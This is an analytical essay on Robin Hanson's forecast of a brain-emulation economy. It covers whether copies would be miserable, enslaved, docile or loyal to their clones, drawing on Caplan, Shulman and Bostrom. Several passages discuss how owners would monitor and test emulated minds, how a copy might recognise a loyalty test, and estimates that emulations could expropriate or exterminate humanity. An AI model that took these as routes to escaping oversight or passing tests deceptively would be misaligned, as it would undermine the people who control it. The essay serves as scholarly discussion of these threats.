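Software could presumably make a worker suffer, so the prediction that emulations would not be in pain depends on employers choosing not to inflict it. Hanson argues that pain must be a poor way to motivate people in advanced jobs because employers hardly ever use it now. Caplan replies that workers today would quit if employers tried, so Hanson's argument depends on emulations being free to leave.

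The main objection is that a worker's willingness would not show that her life was good. Normally, when somebody willingly takes a job, that is some evidence that it suits her, because she could have refused. But an employer who searches ten billion people for somebody willing will find her even if the job is dreadful. Slate Star Codex grants that if everybody is really happy working eighteen hours a day, it is hard to argue against such a world on utilitarian grounds, even though they are happy only because employers selected people who feel that way. It is harder to know whether selecting for willingness would produce people who are happy as well as willing.

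An invented example shows how an employer could find an enthusiastic volunteer whose working life would not be worth living. Suppose that, on a scale where anything above zero is worth living, a certain working life would rate −5 for the average person, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that people misjudge how the life would suit them, with errors that have the same standard deviation. The keenest of ten billion people would then rate it at about +4. But half of the gap between her rating and the mean would, on average, be error, so the life's true value to her would be about −0.5. If the mean were −4, she would rate the life at +5 and its true value to her would be about +0.5, so it would be worth living.

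Hanson has a good reply to part of this. Emulations could watch older copies of themselves doing the same jobs, so they would know far more about what awaited them than anyone choosing a career does now. That would remove most of the error due to ignorance, but it would not help someone who knows what the life is like and accepts it because she thinks she deserves no better.

Hanson can also point to evidence that doesn't rest on willingness. He writes in his summary of the book that the em world does well by utilitarian standards because "productive people are happier", and Duckworth and colleagues' finding about conscientious adults fits that. If misery makes people work badly, employers who select for output will tend to avoid miserable workers even if they don't care about welfare. But productive people today may be happier partly because they have higher pay and status than their neighbours,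 and Hanson expects most wage differences to disappear. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to a later book by Bostrom, lists whether happiness helps people work harder as one consideration in whether emulations would enjoy working all the time, and leaves the answer open. If contented workers were slightly less productive than anxious ones, selection for output would favour the anxious ones.

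Another reply is that selection shaped everyone's attachment to life. Hanson treats ordinary human tastes for comfort, leisure and friendship as products of what once helped populations grow. If an emulation's satisfaction didn't count because selection produced it, ours wouldn't count either. This is a reason not to dismiss the workers' testimony entirely, but it is probably still less reliable than other people's. An employer who picks one person in ten billion for her willingness to do the work is likely to pick someone who is unusually mistaken about the value of her life, and most people alive today weren't selected that way.

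Hanson often says that he is not recommending this future, and in a comment on Econlib he described himself as an expert on facts and not on values. But he asks critics to look at the em world as its residents would before rejecting it. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares these critics to parents thinking of disowning a child, who should first find out what the child enjoys and takes pride in. The advice is sensible for parents, but emulated workers, unlike children, would mostly be copies of people selected because they were glad to have the job.

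## The view that owners would choose the most docile originals

Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong about which people employers would copy. In June 2016 Caplan asked why the few people copied wouldn't be the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who would serve an employer without complaint. If they were, research on ordinary workers would be a poor guide to emulated ones. Hanson then asked him how accurate the book was. Caplan's answer, which Hanson reproduced in *My Questions For Bryan*, was that at least 90 per cent of the details are wrong if employers copy such people and treat them as slaves.

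Hanson complained that Caplan had asserted this without arguing for it, so in July Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps. He argued that neither most people nor the law would see emulations as human. Humans would at first control which brains they copied and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could enslave the copies and would have a self-interested reason to do so. Apart from morality and law, the only reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know exactly what each one can do, but owners of emulations could find out by running test copies. Humans would not lose control later, because workers chosen for docility don't organise rebellions. He concluded that most emulations would in effect be slaves with little human personality.

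Hanson doubts that digital workers would be enslaved, and finds it much harder to believe that owners would choose the most docile originals. Either prediction could be true without the other, since an owner might enslave a brilliant but quarrelsome worker, and an employer of free workers might prefer meek ones.

### Whether people would see emulations as human

Caplan argues that empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, which is why people feel only a little of it for other animals. He expects people to feel even less for emulations and to treat them much like video game characters. As evidence, he mentions episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change at once when somebody who looks human turns out to be a machine. A reader replied that television is extremely weak evidence, and mentioned a story he had read whose hero felt terrible guilt after hurting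 a household robot built to shriek and bleed.

Hanson responded in *Human Seems Low Dimensional* by citing a survey that Gray and colleagues published in *Science* in 2007. They asked 2,400 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot. A single factor, which reflected how capable a character seemed of pain, fear, joy and similar states, explained 88 per cent of the variation in the mental capacities that people attributed to the characters. It also had a correlation of 0.85 with wanting to avoid harming them. Hanson infers that people respond to how much a thing seems to feel, and that what it is made of would matter only a little. He attributes the robot's low score to its seeming to have no pain, desires or personality, and argues that emulations would be more expressive than most humans. He offered to bet 10,000 dollars at even odds that a larger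 survey with lifelike fictional robots would support his view. Caplan declined, partly because he doubted that survey answers would predict much about how people actually behave.

That doubt is reasonable, since most people would agree that a pig can feel pain, and most of them eat pork. But emulations, unlike pigs, could argue their case, and some would be very good lawyers. The reader who objected to the television evidence also pointed out that emulations could beg for their lives and contact their local government representatives. Sympathy might therefore win them legal protection in some countries and not in others, and Caplan's argument requires only a few places where they have none.

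### Who would agree to be scanned

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers the claim that humans would control the first copies by arguing that somebody has to supply the brains. Early scans would destroy the brain, so he argues that either the first people scanned see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. Hanson expects well-paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery, and such people would be unlikely to give up their bodies to become someone's property.

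This makes a bad start less likely but doesn't rule it out. A volunteer may expect decent treatment and be mistaken, and she can't undo the scan if the law later changes. Some people scanned might not be volunteers in the full sense. Cryonics patients would have made their arrangements long before anyone knew what rights an emulation would have. In his reply to Caplan, Hanson also expects early scans of the most promising young children, who can't give informed consent. A dying person who agreed with Caplan that emulations feel nothing might sell a scan of her brain to provide for her family.

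qntm's self-published short story "Lena" (2021) imagines how a volunteer might lose control of his copies. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain. The man survives the scan and at first gives permission for each copy, but courts later decide that he has no right to control how others use it, and it becomes the most widely copied brain image in the world. Most other scanned people panic when an operator starts them up. His copies wake calm and willing to work, which saves the computing time operators would otherwise spend on securing cooperation. The story illustrates how a volunteer's trust and goodwill could become the reason strangers prefer to exploit him, though it is not evidence of what would happen.

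Hanson concedes in *The Future of Slavery* that if slavery is allowed and even one productive emulation is enslaved, copies of it "could fill a whole slave sector". This undermines any argument that relies on docile people being rare. If only one person in a million would put up with some kind of treatment, there would be 10,000 such people among ten billion. That is too few for an employer today to staff an industry, but someone who can make copies needs only one. Hanson's point also limits what the volunteer argument can prove, since that argument would have to hold for every productive person scanned.

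The same reasoning applies to free workers, because copies of one capable person who accepted low pay could fill a whole free sector. Supply would therefore limit neither kind of labour. Hanson concludes that demand matters instead, meaning how many jobs slaves would do more cheaply than free workers.

### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and calls someone a slave when another person owns all three. An owner might use these rights for "full control", directing the work closely and threatening pain, as on a galley or a cotton plantation. Or he might use a "debt" arrangement, in which the worker chooses her own job and home but must pay off a loan.

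Full control works where effort is easy to see, but it does badly where the worker has to use her judgement and knows things about the job that the owner doesn't. Hanson expects most emulated workers to have jobs of the second kind. He concludes that a debt would bring in about as much money as slavery without damaging the worker's motivation, although he accepts that full control would probably be more efficient in some parts of such a large economy. He based these conclusions on a quick review of the economics of slavery. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, says parts of that review are simply wrong.

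Caplan replies that terror motivates people even in complex work, provided they can't leave. His example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists worked under the threat of execution and built a bomb quickly. Hanson had remarked that slaves under Stalin and Hitler weren't known for high productivity. Caplan answers that the labour camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies, so their output shows little about what an owner who wanted output could get. He is probably right about the camps, but one project's success under threat doesn't show how it would have gone without the threat.

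The two also disagree about pay. A reader of Hanson's post took Caplan to be claiming that owners would favour docile workers because they ask for little money, and objected that this makes wages depend on what workers demand. If they did, the reader argued, some of the most productive people alive would be working for very little because they never thought to ask for more, and firms would be searching for them. If the market sets the wage, an emulation either accepts the going rate or doesn't exist, however meek or assertive she is.

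Low wages also make slavery less profitable. A reader of Hanson's post on slavery pointed out that if free emulations earned only 0.1 per cent more than subsistence, an owner who spent that much on monitoring would gain nothing by enslaving them. In the running example, a free lawyer would cost 1.001 an hour and an enslaved one 1.00 plus the cost of guarding her. If customers even slightly preferred free labour, using the free lawyer would be more profitable.

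This argument is much weaker when wages are higher. If free workers earned four times their running costs, the top of Hanson's range, slavery would save up to 3.00 an hour. In the first years, when contract lawyers might still earn 50 an hour, it would save 49. Owners would therefore be most tempted to enslave emulations at the beginning, when humans still decided whom to scan and how the copies lived. Caplan's argument starts from this period. He adds that treating emulations well would become increasingly expensive as the emulated economy grew. The total cost would rise with the number of workers, but the saving from enslaving each one would shrink as competition pushed wages down.

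### Test copies and threats

Past slave owners often combined threats with rewards, which Caplan explains by their not knowing how much each slave could produce. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves in ten. If he set a low target, the best workers would have no reason to try harder.

With emulations, he thinks an owner could find the right target by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and recording what they achieved. The owner would then hold all later copies to that standard under threat of horrible pain. If the test copies of a lawyer could manage at most 12 contracts an hour, the owner could demand 11. Every instance starts from the same stored state, so all could meet the target, and the owner would seldom have to carry out the threat.

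Peter McCluskey, commenting below Caplan's post, objected that this works only if tasks change little over long periods of the workers' own time. A human owner who checked once a day would see ordinary workers about every three or four of their years, roughly as often as a shipowner centuries ago saw sailors on the longest voyages. He thought the gap for top managers would be more like millennia. Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human gives a gap of 2.7 years, close to McCluskey's figure for ordinary workers, but the figure for managers requires speeds several hundred times higher. Even at the lower speed, the owner couldn't tell whether a lawyer who had drafted only nine contracts an hour for the past year was shirking or had been given harder contracts.

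Slowing the workers down wouldn't solve this, because a thousand instances at human speed do as much work in a day as one instance at a thousand times that speed. Humans couldn't supervise that many hours of work, so the owner would need emulated overseers. McCluskey expects emulated managers to feel empathy for their workers, as human managers do. An owner might avoid this by choosing callous overseers, as Caplan says plantation owners did. But overseers who make decisions for years without instructions have a great deal of power, and McCluskey thinks a firm that restricted this power would lose out to one that gave its managers more discretion. He also sees nothing to stop emulations from founding their own companies and growing rich before humans could react.

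Both economists compare the owners to shareholders. In a comment below the first review, Hanson answered a reader who expected humans to stay in control by pointing out how little control shareholders have over public companies. Caplan replies that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars themselves. The comparison partly supports both of them, since shareholders receive the profits but can't direct the daily work. Owners of emulations could likewise grow rich without anything like full control, and their arrangement with the workers might end up closer to the debt Hanson describes.

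### Why docile slaves would be cheaper

Hanson could see how a lack of sympathy might lead to slavery, but not why it would make the slaves docile. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he suggested that Caplan might be assuming a human passion for domination. Caplan answered that docile slaves are simply more profitable, because owners don't have to spend resources torturing and scaring them. That was why slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them submit. Science fiction is full of humans genetically engineered to be model slaves, and he thinks emulation would be a quicker way to get the same result.

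A small saving would be enough for owners to choose one worker over another of nearly equal ability. Suppose the second-best person in the world at a job is only about three per cent less productive than the best. If guarding the best added five per cent to her costs and the second best needed no guards, owners would copy the second best.

The example of the breakers, however, supports choosing docile templates more than choosing docile originals, because an owner needs to break an emulation only once and can then save and copy the result. The reader who thought slavery unprofitable at subsistence wages made an exception for a similar case, in which an owner punishes one emulation severely and afterwards only pretends he will punish its copies. An owner with such methods could start with the most gifted person he could get, whatever her temperament. Caplan's cost argument would then favour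 docile originals only if breaking people made them worse at the job.

Hanson also argues that docility would compete with other useful traits. Employers value it now, but they value many other things more, so the workers they most want are far from the most docile. According to Hanson, Caplan claims that such trade-offs will disappear once employers can choose from a billion or more people. A rough calculation suggests that they would shrink but not disappear. If docility is unrelated to ability, and ability follows the bell curve that Hanson used for the world's best worker, then among ten billion people the best worker in the most docile one per cent would produce about 84 per cent as much as the best worker of all. The figure would be about 70 per cent for the most docile one in ten thousand and about 55 per cent for the most docile one in a million.

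An owner would therefore limit himself to the most docile one per cent only if controlling the best worker added at least 19 per cent to the cost of running her. He would limit himself to the most docile one in a million only if it added more than 80 per cent. Owners might well give up some productivity for docility, but Caplan's humble workaholics without much personality are an extreme type, and they would be the best choice only if guarding other workers were very expensive.

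Hanson also argues that docility would matter so much more than other traits only if rebellions were frequent and costly. If they are, slaves are a bad investment. If owners prevent them by choosing extremely docile people, they lose workers who take the initiative, think carefully or persuade others. In both cases free workers have the advantage. But rebellions would not have to be frequent for docility to matter this much, because a precaution can be worth having even if the harm it prevents rarely happens. Banks pay for vaults although few robbers get into them. The loss of capable workers is a more serious difficulty for Caplan, if initiative and docility really do conflict.

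As evidence that docility and productivity conflict, Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like. He also mentions the best-paid actors, musicians, athletes and writers. A few of them can supply the whole world, and the entertainment industry can choose them from everyone alive, yet they are not extremely docile. These examples show that a search among billions need not select docile people. But a film star can be difficult partly because there is only one of her, so a studio that fires her loses her talent. An owner who had her scan could delete a difficult copy and start another.

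### How much of the book would be wrong

Hanson thought that most of his book would still hold even if emulations were docile, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan used a random number generator to draw them from three of the book's six parts, on economics, organisation and sociology. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he agreed that being able to copy whole productive teams would help productive firms displace the others. But he saw no reason for robot-like emulations to form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. Hanson had also supposed that emulations, who never fall physically ill, might plead temporary mental illness to escape social obligations. Caplan replied that they wouldn't make excuses for anything. He wasn't sure how to score the exercise, but ended up "more inclined to say Robin's only 80% wrong".

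Hanson counted differently in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Of the 23 passages Caplan had quoted, he set aside four in which he thought Caplan had misread him, disputed a word or declined to judge. Caplan accepted seven of the remaining 19, so by Caplan's judgements Hanson was wrong on 63 per cent of them. Six of the 12 disagreements came from the premise that emulations would be robot-like, and not counting those six as errors lowered the figure to 31 per cent.

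Hanson traces two more of the disagreements to Caplan's belief that emulations would own nothing. Together, Caplan's assumptions about who gets copied and how owners treat them account for eight of the 19 passages, or 42 per cent. A large part of the book therefore depends on one premise, though much less than 90 per cent. With so few passages, the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish between 63 and 80. It also measures only how often Caplan disagrees with Hanson, and Caplan may be wrong.

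Hanson and Caplan held a public debate on 17 October 2016 on the resolution "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages" (Soho Forum, *2016 Events*, 2016). Hanson argued for it and Caplan against. In his report, Caplan (2016) complained that Hanson had retreated to a weak sense of "dominate", which meant being the most important part of a field. Hanson said that tractors already dominate agriculture and denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. Caplan also reported that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant to say "at most" 30 per cent.

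Caplan had earlier reached a similar figure. Emulations live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over the year's hundred or so generations would be about 40 per cent. He offered this as a criticism of Hanson's scenario, because he thinks emulations selected for docility would pose no serious threat. If people believed him, they would have a reason other than profit to choose docile originals. A government afraid of being overthrown might require firms to copy only docile people, even if the copies produced less.

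## The view that loyalty to the copy group would be selected

A worker can accept deletion without being docile if she cares more about what her copies are trying to achieve than about her own survival. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He thinks such groups could easily come to make up most of the emulated population in an unregulated market.

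### What a loyal group could do more cheaply

People get tired, bored and distracted, and they do no work while asleep. A loyal group could avoid these losses on short tasks by running a spur for each task from the saved state in which a member worked best, then deleting the spur. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. On a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job required. The group would then save that copy's state and make new copies from it for each part of the work.

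The group gets that increase only once, but the benefits of experiments would accumulate. Shulman imagines a group putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, making the best the template for the next round, and deleting the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery, although most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The group would have to delete the failures to free their hardware for the next trial. If each round raised output by one per cent, 70 rounds would double it. Some discoveries would work only on the mind that produced them, so rivals couldn't use them.

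The group could test loyalty in the same way, with psychological examinations and staged temptations, and then rely on workers copied from the tested state instead of watching each one. Suppose an ordinary firm needs 100 of every 1,000 workers to supervise the others. A loyal group that needed only 50 supervisors would have 950 workers drafting contracts instead of 900, and would produce almost six per cent more for the same cost. That is nearly twice the lead that the best worker in the world has over the second best under Hanson's bell curve.

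Loyalty tests would leave some risk. If 3,000 copies each face a different temptation and none gives in, the true rate of betrayal is probably below one in 1,000, but a group of a billion could still contain nearly a million traitors. Copies might also betray the group at the same time, since a bribe that wins over one fresh copy should win over any other in the same state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a clever emulation may guess that a temptation is a test.

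Loyal copies would also be less tempted to undercut one another's wages. Shulman argues that a superorganism could limit its own numbers and so recover the cost of its experiments without relying on patents or courts.

### Why a copy would put the group first

Copying a person does not by itself produce a group with shared aims. Bostrom points out that if Bob is selfish, his copy will be selfish too, but each will care about himself, not the other. A thousand copies of a selfish lawyer would therefore have conflicting interests, since each would want the same promotion for himself.

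Shulman thinks several combinations of beliefs and values could make people willing to sacrifice themselves for their copies. Some people would feel that they survive if a similar enough mind survives. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. He acknowledges that this is only partial support, because the person who steps out of the machine remembers everything up to the journey, while the copies that outlive one deleted in the evening would not remember her day.

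Other people would regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

Even a founder who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about one another. Suppose she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both. If one copy could give up an hour of leisure to save the other copy three hours, she would want it to do so, but a selfish copy would refuse. She therefore has a reason to undergo, before she is copied, whatever training would make the copies generous to each other.

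### Loyal workers and docile ones

A docile worker obeys whoever is in charge, while a loyal one accepts an order, or her own deletion, because it serves a goal she has. If a thief stole a copy of each, the docile copy would probably work for him as readily as for her previous employer. The loyal copy might refuse, sabotage the work or try to warn her clan.

Shulman gives the example of two powers that can each destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care mainly about themselves would see a first strike as a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas members of a superorganism would see it as no worse than everyday deletion and replacement, since they could rebuild their numbers with the spoils of war. A population whose members give up their lives without complaint could therefore still be exceptionally dangerous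 to its neighbours.

An employer might not want workers who are loyal to their copy group, since threatening to delete them would do little to end a strike. The owners Caplan describes would have good reason to avoid them, unless the workers were loyal to the owner. Shulman expects governments to want that kind of loyalty. A state could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one carefully tested mind, and might use them to protect a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent tyranny.

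### The comparison with worker insects

In a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman compared superorganisms to social insects and to the cells of a body. A worker honeybee that dies stinging an intruder usually has no offspring, but she protects a queen who carries many of the same genes. Copies of one person are more closely related than worker bees are.

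But relatedness does not give an emulation a motive to sacrifice herself. Natural selection shaped the bee's behaviour over millions of years. Econlib's *The Cooperative Ape* notes that the ants in a colony do not consciously choose to work together or negotiate how to do it. An emulation has a human mind and her own plans, and she can change her mind about the group. Identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, still want separate lives.

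A worker bee also can't usually found a colony, whereas any escaped copy could start a new clan. If a worker escaped because she dreaded deletion, her copies would dread it too, and they might multiply at the group's expense, as cancer cells do in a body. Making every new copy from the tested template would reduce this danger, because new copies normally wouldn't inherit a change in one worker's attitudes.

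### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that most of the gains Shulman describes don't require shared values. Property rights, contracts and trade could achieve them cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and they managed without devotion to a larger organism. Emulations have an advantage over farmers because they can accept the terms of a copy's life before it begins, including that it will end when the copy can no longer pay to live. This would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less strongly than a superorganism would select for devotion.

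Loyalty within a clan would not stop other clans from robbing or enslaving it, so the clans would also need property rights. Hanson thinks that once a legal system exists to enforce those rights between clans, applying it among copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

He argues that loyalty also has disadvantages. Evolution has already made people good at working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. A group that makes all its copies from one central mind would also learn less, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learnt. The mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Suppose the central mind can draft nine wills or nine shipping contracts an hour, while a rival clan trains a separate specialist for each who can draft ten. The loyal group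 would be ten per cent behind, which would more than cancel its six per cent saving on supervisors.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a group could start with one versatile person and train some copies as accountants and others as engineers. It would then have varied skills, though not varied talents. But each branch would have years of its own experience, so the group would have to work harder to keep the branches' values the same.

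Shulman imagines rival groups enforcing treaties through joint inspection teams whose members are regularly restored to saved states so they can't carry secrets home. He thinks such arrangements might eventually unite the world under a single authority. Much of Hanson's reply concerns the scale of such coordination. He says that families and firms share values more closely than nations do, and that even groups that agree perfectly about values can coordinate poorly. He grants that loyal organisations might be "a bit larger" than present ones, and that workers in one trade may all be copies of the same intensely trained emulation and would therefore coordinate a bit better.

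The objections are stronger against a world-spanning superorganism than against a loyal clan of contract lawyers, but whether employers would copy loyal people depends mainly on clans like the lawyers'. Hanson's concession matters a great deal for such clans, because "a bit better" could be enough. When wages are at subsistence, a clan that is one per cent more productive can displace all its rivals.

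Contracts also work less well for spurs than for farmers. A spur will be gone by evening, so her employer can't offer her a pay rise next year or threaten to dismiss her next month. It can pay her clan a bonus for careful work, but that will motivate her only if she cares about the clan. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, so some loyalty to one's copies seems more useful than he allows. But it need not be extreme, since many people work carefully on their last day in a job.

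Bostrom thinks loyalty would give the greatest advantage where the law forbids employers to delete workers against their will. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 workers half the time and 500 the other half. If none of them would agree to stop, the firm would have to run all 1,000 throughout and pay a third more than the work required. It would avoid this cost if workers deleted themselves when no longer needed, but also if idle workers merely agreed to run very slowly. Where employers may delete anyone, loyalty would mainly save them the trouble of supervising workers and overcoming their resistance.

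None of this would justify choosing only extremely loyal people if they were much less able. On the bell curve used earlier for docility, a clan would have to cut its costs by at least 19 per cent to make up for choosing from the most loyal one per cent of people. Better supervision alone would probably not save that much. Using short-lived copies might, but people who accepted their deletion as part of a fair contract could provide the same saving.

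### How long copies would go on agreeing

Copies that start with the same values may not keep them. Shulman's remedy is for members to consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values have changed much. In the firm with a thousand lawyers, the nine hundred spurs would have only a day to change, but the hundred long-lived lawyers could change over years.

As a rough illustration, suppose values drift at random, so that the typical difference between two copies' values grows with the square root of time. Copies that had lived apart for twenty years would then differ about 85 times as much as copies that had lived apart for a day. Real change would be less regular. Two copies in the same office might drift in the same direction, and a single betrayal might change someone more than ten uneventful years. Nobody has evidence from actual emulations about how quickly values would diverge.

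Frequent resets also destroy what the worker has learnt. Bostrom suggests that a trained shop assistant might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but someone writing a book needs to remember what she wrote yesterday. Managers and researchers would need long memories too. So the group would find it hardest to prevent drift among the people whose decisions mattered most.

It would have to take new templates from these long-lived members to keep their skills. Any change in their values would then pass to every later copy. The copies would still agree with one another, which might be enough for the group to work well, but after many such updates they might no longer agree with the original.

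A saved state would at least show what an earlier member valued. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) goes much further, arguing that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it, and attributes to Shulman the intuition that they resemble a small file, easy to store and share. If Hanson is right, an emulated group could keep the founder's scan forever and still struggle to give her values to an experienced engineer without losing what the engineer had learnt.

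Competition would make the problem worse. Shulman expects groups to face pressure to adopt alterations that raise output even if they raise the risk of insanity or changed values, because a group that held back might fall below subsistence. He suggests choosing benevolent people as early templates, hoping that groups made from them could cooperate to restrain competition before their values changed too much.

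### Willing workers in Bostrom's economy

Bostrom describes a broader selection for willing workers in *Superintelligence*. He doubts it would matter much whether emulated workers were slaves or employees. If wages are at subsistence, both get only what they need to keep running. If the law forced wages higher, investors could copy compliant people who would choose to give the surplus back. He calls such workers "voluntary slaves" and thinks employers might find suitable personalities among existing humans.

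A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, apparently Robin Hanson since another reader addressed him as Robin, called selection for donating wages "fanciful". He argued that workers on near-subsistence wages would have little to give away, and that poor people's lives have usually been very different from slaves' lives. Another commenter replied that it would be easy to find people who would allow almost anything to happen to their copies, because they wouldn't identify with them. Such a person would be a very bad founder for a superorganism, but her indifference could suit an investor as well as loyalty would.

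Bostrom imagines employers in this economy routinely ending workers' lives and replacing them whenever demand falls, a better template appears, or resting a tired worker would cost more than replacing him. They might also reset workers in sensitive jobs so that nobody had time to organise a conspiracy. A typical short-lived worker would remember graduating at the top of his class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech, and would start the day eager to do his utmost for his employer. He would be loyal to the employer, and strong enough loyalty of this kind may be hard to tell from docility.

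Bostrom thinks competition gives no assurance that workers who are eager to work would enjoy it. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), an online excerpt from the book, begins with evidence that people are moderately happy now, rating their happiness in international surveys at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. He is reluctant to infer much from this, because owners could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. They would choose whichever mood made it most productive, so an emulation in pleasant surroundings might still be unhappy.

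That mood might not be a happy one. Cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors partly because it signaled health and good prospects, but an employer with full records of a worker's performance would have little use for that signal. Happy people may also be more inclined to fanciful, creative thinking, and in many jobs an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might produce more. Bostrom claims only that we don't know this is false. He thinks the emulation economy could be close to paradise if joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive state.

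In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that art, humour and play would survive as ways of impressing others. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but emulations can reproduce by copying. An auditor could verify a worker's abilities more efficiently than the worker could demonstrate them through display. Competitive display may also have no value in itself, as when rival chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

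A superorganism that owned itself could decide its members' moods without an investor's approval. It might spend some of its profits on making them happier, though it could afford this only while it stayed ahead of its rivals. Bostrom suggests that workers should at least have some way to choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not living. This option would protect people who put their own welfare first, but a member who would die for her group might also keep working in misery for its sake.

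## Whether compliance raises output

Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would favour whichever people, training and working methods produce the most per minute of an emulation's time. They disagree about whether docile people would be among the most productive. Nobody can test this on emulations, but there is evidence from slave owners, who had money at stake in judging what made a forced worker valuable, and from psychologists, who have compared personality with success in ordinary jobs. All of this evidence comes from settings where workers could not be copied, so applying it to settings where they could be takes some arithmetic.

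### Effort and care

Threatening a worker with pain can make her work harder but also do worse work. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) used this to explain why owners drove some slaves with the whip but rewarded and even freed others. Its economic model separates effort, or how hard someone works, from care, or how well she avoids mistakes and damage. All work needs some of both. Someone who digs a ditch twice as fast gets nearly twice as much dug, and a clumsy stroke does little damage, but pruning vines twice as fast may ruin plants that took years to grow.

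Part of the explanation is arousal, or how keyed up a person is. Fenoaltea notes that anger, which raises arousal, helps with physical tasks but not with mental ones. He also cites a disputed estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. Dari-Mattiacci summarises the argument in *Slavery and Freedom*, writing that the prospect of pain makes people anxious and that anxious people are careless.

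As an invented example, suppose a threat raises effort by 30 per cent and lowers care by 30 per cent, and output equals effort to the power *a* times care to the power 1 − *a*, where *a* is higher for work that depends more on effort. For ditch-digging, with *a* at 0.9, the threat raises output by 22 per cent. For pruning, with *a* at 0.2, it lowers output by 21 per cent. The threat raises output only where *a* is above about 0.58, and even then the owner has to pay an overseer.

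The historical pattern mostly fits the model. In the silver mines of Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Slave miners in the Colombian Chocó often gained their freedom, but Fenoaltea points out that they extracted metal from loose deposits, where care mattered more than strength. Explanations like this could be found for almost any counterexample, so it helps that he also estimates how much damage a careless worker could do. On American plantations, the property at risk was worth about a quarter as much as an average slave. In Roman vineyards, the improvements made in planting the vines that one ordinary slave tended had cost about five times his price. Even if the owner also kept four dependents for each such worker, the improvements would be worth about the price of an ordinary slave for each slave he kept.

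Owners could also redesign a job to make it depend more on effort. The National Humanities Center describes how plantations adopted gang labour, which split cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could watch closely. Field hands worked in step under a driver with a whip. Bourne, an economic historian, reports that this system contributed to plantation profits, and cites a much criticised estimate that a slave farm produced 53 per cent more than a free farm with the same land, livestock, machinery and labour. But even these owners offered bonuses, let enslaved workers stop early when they had finished their tasks, and gave some of them their own plots to farm.

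Fenoaltea's model is about how to motivate workers, but it also bears on which workers to choose, because a docile worker might not need threatening. If fear makes lawyers careless, an owner who would otherwise have to frighten them has a good reason to find lawyers who obey calmly. Docility would then be especially valuable in careful work, where Hanson thinks slavery does badly. The more often Caplan is right that terror works even in complex jobs, the less owners need docile people. A paid lawyer who likes her job is also calm, so docile workers have this advantage over frightened workers but not over willing ones.

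### Mistaken punishments

Dari-Mattiacci gives a different explanation for the rewards. Owners don't have to carry out a threat that works, but they have to pay a reward every time it works. They therefore prefer threats when they can easily see whether a slave has worked hard. When they can't, they punish some slaves who did work hard, and they have to make the punishment harsher to preserve the incentive. Harsh and frequent punishments injure slaves the owners have paid to buy and train, so rewards eventually become cheaper.

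Suppose an owner watching people pick cotton punishes 96 per cent of those who idle and, by mistake, 1 per cent of those who work hard. Hard work then reduces the chance of punishment by 95 percentage points. The same owner judges bookkeeping much less accurately, and punishes 39 per cent of idle bookkeepers and 20 per cent of diligent ones, a difference of only 19 points. To give the bookkeepers an equally strong motive, he would have to make the punishment five times as severe, and he would punish diligent workers twenty times as often. If punishing a cotton picker loses the owner one day's work and punishing a bookkeeper loses him five, he would lose, on average, a day's work for every day a diligent bookkeeper worked.

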